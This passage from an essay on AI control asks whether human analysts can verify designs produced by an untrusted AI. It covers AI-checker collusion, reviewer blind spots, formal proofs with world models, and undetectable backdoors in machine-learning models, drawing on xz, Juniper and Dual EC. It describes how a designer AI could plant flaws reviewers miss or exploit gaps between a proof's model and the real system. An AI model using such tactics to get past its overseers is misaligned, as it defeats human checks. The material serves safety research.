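DARPA's competition supports Leike on this, but his method only corrects a second model's false alarms. It doesn't catch what that model misses, such as the 51% of back doors in compiled programs that the best model failed to find.

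Yudkowsky has a further objection to using one AI to check another. A sufficiently capable designer might offer to share whatever it gained with any checker that let its design through. The two could reach this agreement without communicating if each could reason reliably about the other's code. He says that human-level intelligences can't make this kind of agreement. None of the cases involves one, so they aren't evidence for or against this objection.

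### Problems that reviewers do not know to look for

John Wentworth, a third alignment researcher, thinks Christiano's confidence in checking explains most of their disagreements about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says that if he thoroughly researched his keyboard, water bottle, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. He missed these flaws when he bought the products because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturers had no reason to do better. He expects people who delegate research to AI to have the same trouble.

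The manufacturers in his example put their effort into what customers notice, without meaning to harm anyone. An AI that learned to satisfy reviewers might do the same without planting flaws, and its designs would be weakest where reviewers seldom looked.

Wentworth's argument fits xz and Juniper well. Distributions did not know to compare xz's release archive with its repository, and a reviewer of Juniper's firewalls would have had no reason to worry about longer random numbers. The argument fits Hack-a-Vote less well, since the students found most of the hacks without knowing what kind to expect. Dual EC is a partial counterexample, because the outside experts knew what to pay attention to, although the users who relied on NIST did not.

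A commenter on Wentworth's essay explains why checking someone else's work can be harder than doing it oneself. An engineer writing her own code can stick to techniques she understands, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever techniques a stranger chose. A company with competent engineers may therefore find it more practical to build a plain update service itself than to review an AI's elaborate one.

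Another participant distinguishes work that a reviewer is unsure about from work that she wrongly believes she understands. She can reject the first kind or ask for an explanation, so only the second kind is dangerous. This distinction helps test the rule, suggested in the discussion of Pvote, that reviewers should reject obscure code. The rule would have kept out Dual EC's unexplained points, but also the DES tables, which were good. It would probably not have stopped xz's "random" test files, Juniper's longer random numbers or the command-line option in Hack-a-Vote, because reviewers thought they understood all three.

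*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* says the intuition that checking is easy comes from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Solutions to these problems are easy to check by definition, which leaves open whether reviewing a design is such a problem.

Half of it does. Let Works(*D*, *a*) mean that attack *a* succeeds against design *D*. Then

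*D* is unsafe if Works(*D*, *a*) is true for at least one *a*

*D* is safe if Works(*D*, *a*) is false for every *a*.

An engineer can check a claim that a design is unsafe by trying the one attack presented as evidence, but there are too many possible attacks to show that a design is safe by trying them one at a time. If an attack consists of ten steps in order, each chosen from 30 possibilities, there are 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible sequences. Testing them all at one per second would take about 19 million years.

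Christiano's claim therefore holds well for reports that a flaw exists, and Wentworth's holds well for reports that there are no flaws. A company needs the second kind of report to approve a design. Unless its analysts can rule out whole classes of attack at once, they will approve the design after failing to find an attack, even though the AI may have planted an attack path that they missed.

### Proofs and explicit models of the world

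A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of attacks at once. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide similar assurance, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They point out that people who try to break a system can miss its serious flaws. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

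Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and only levels 8 and above give the strong guarantees they want. Fuzzing, which the teams in DARPA's competition used, is at level 4 or 5.

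The analysts need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro rely on this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that a system, however intelligent, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible", so people could demand a safety proof even from an AI whose workings nobody understands. This is the most direct answer to Yudkowsky in the dispute, because the soundness of a proof doesn't depend on how capable its author is.

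The update service shows what analysts would gain. They might assume that an attacker controls the distribution server and can send any data at any time, and then require that no client ever replaces a version with an older one. If *v*(*t*) is the version a client is running at time *t*, the requirement is

*v*(*t*₁) ≤ *v*(*t*₂) whenever *t*₁ is earlier than *t*₂.

Analysts can check this rule without listing the ways to break it. If the model of the client includes the repair routine that deletes the stored version number, any attempted proof will fail at that routine, and a model checker could show the sequence of events that breaks the rule. The analysts replace a list of attack paths with a description of what the attacker can do, which is usually much shorter.

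But they still have to write that description. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates programs from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and contain no vulnerabilities of specified classes. The world model includes a threat model that describes what the attacker can and can't do. Threat modeling is therefore still necessary, and an omission in it could still invalidate the result.

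Suppose the analysts treat version numbers as ordinary whole numbers, while the design stores them in a single byte. The proof would succeed, but clients would accept version 8 again after release 256. An untrusted designer that knew the model could look for such differences between the model and the finished system. The designer therefore must not write the model, or at least must not be the only one to check it.

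### The model as the weak point

The main criticism of guaranteed safety is that the world is too complicated to model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an early version of this criticism by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. This is a remote worry for an update service, which depends on well-understood hardware, but researchers have already broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of their chips.

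Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers. They say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. An AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would also show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. And a model can include its own uncertainty. If a model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least

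(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001 per day, the guarantee for a year is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. But someone has to judge ε, and a value based on honest designs will be far too low for a designer that searches for the model's errors. The same problem applies to the catch-all branch of an attack tree.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system in use for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. This might have caught the xz back door, which slowed logins by half a second, if the model had included the login server's usual speed. It would not have helped with Dual EC, because the generator behaved exactly as its standard described.

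Andrew Dickson develops the criticism at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the tool guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave most of the risk in place. Human bodies and societies are even harder to model; in 2022, researchers could simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes.

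One published reply objects that Dickson attacks stronger claims than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their examples of near-term goals include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which would not require simulating the human body, and a machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. Even a fairly sceptical critic may accept goals like the secure login. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological models would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, but he is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software.

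An update service is therefore one of the better candidates for a proof. But the xz attack targeted the very property that nobody can log in without the correct credentials. A proof about OpenSSH's own code would have remained valid while Jia Tan's code ran in the same memory. To exclude the attack, the modeler would first have had to notice the link to xz.

Dickson's most damaging point for software may be that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. The machine could contain a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect, so he thinks any guarantee would have to come with intensive, continuous inspection. The xz attack involved this kind of mismatch, between the public repository and the release archive. At Juniper, a proof about the firewall's code as the company wrote it would not have covered the constant that an attacker substituted in 2012. Reproducible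 builds help with software, but they would not reveal a modified chip.

Hack-a-Vote supports the use of proofs, because trying to prove that the code met a precise requirement, that the totals equal the votes cast, would have exposed the changes to the count wherever they were in the code. Dual EC, Juniper and xz show the risk of relying on proofs alone, because in each case the danger came through something that a natural specification would have left out.

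### Back doors that no efficient test can detect

For some back doors, there is a mathematical limit on what any analyst can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

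The first of the two main results covers every classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories. The firm adds a routine that reads part of each input as a message and part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's answer. Without the signing key, the bank could test the model indefinitely on inputs of its choice and would almost certainly never see it misbehave. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. However, a bank that inspected the model's internals might well see the signature routine, which this construction isn't designed to hide.

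The second result holds even if the bank sees every number in the model and all the training data, but it covers only particular kinds of model. In the main example, the model calculates many features of an input *x*, each of the form

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)),

where *g* is a list of random numbers, *b* is a random shift and *g*·*x* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It then takes a weighted sum of the features and approves the loan if the sum is positive. A dishonest firm draws each *g* from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Because of the pattern, adding the secret key to *x* changes every *g*·*x* by about one half, give or take a whole number. This reverses the sign of the cosine. If the expression in the inner brackets was 0.1, for instance, the feature changes from 0.81 to −0.81. When every feature changes sign, so does the sum,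 and a rejection becomes an approval.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient program can tell such a model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. They prove a similar result for another simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Their paper left open whether anyone can hide a back door this thoroughly in large networks trained by the usual methods.

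The theorem does not extend to every design, because the back door has to be hidden among arbitrary parts. An honestly trained model contains thousands of random numbers, and nobody expects an explanation for each one. An ordinary design has far fewer arbitrary parts, so analysts can demand a reason for each component or replace it with a simpler one. The repair routine in the update service is hard to recognise as dangerous, but no theorem rules out discovering the danger by asking what the routine deletes.

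Dual EC is the closest real case, although reviewers could see from its design that a secret key could exist. The theorem would apply more directly to an AI's design if the design included a trained model of a suitable kind, such as one that flags suspicious packages. The company's analysts, however capable, could not clear that component by inspecting it.

The theorem also applies to the AI that writes the design. If someone planted a back door in the AI during its training, the company might be unable to find it by studying the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the verifier check the AI's output instead, which doesn't require anyone to understand or trust the AI. That check could still find a flaw in an update service the AI designed, even if the back door in the AI itself is undetectable.

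Goldwasser and colleagues look for remedies that don't depend on detection. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the firm used them correctly, much as NIST could have generated its own *Q*. This works only if the bank knows which training method it wants and is buying only computing power. If the bank is also buying the firm's expertise, the firm can hide its influence in the choice of method.

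The bank could instead add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers. This blocks any back door that relies on changes much smaller than the noise, but a firm that knows how much noise to expect can design the back door to need larger changes. Adding more noise makes the model less accurate. Training the model a little further may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training procedure no longer changes it.
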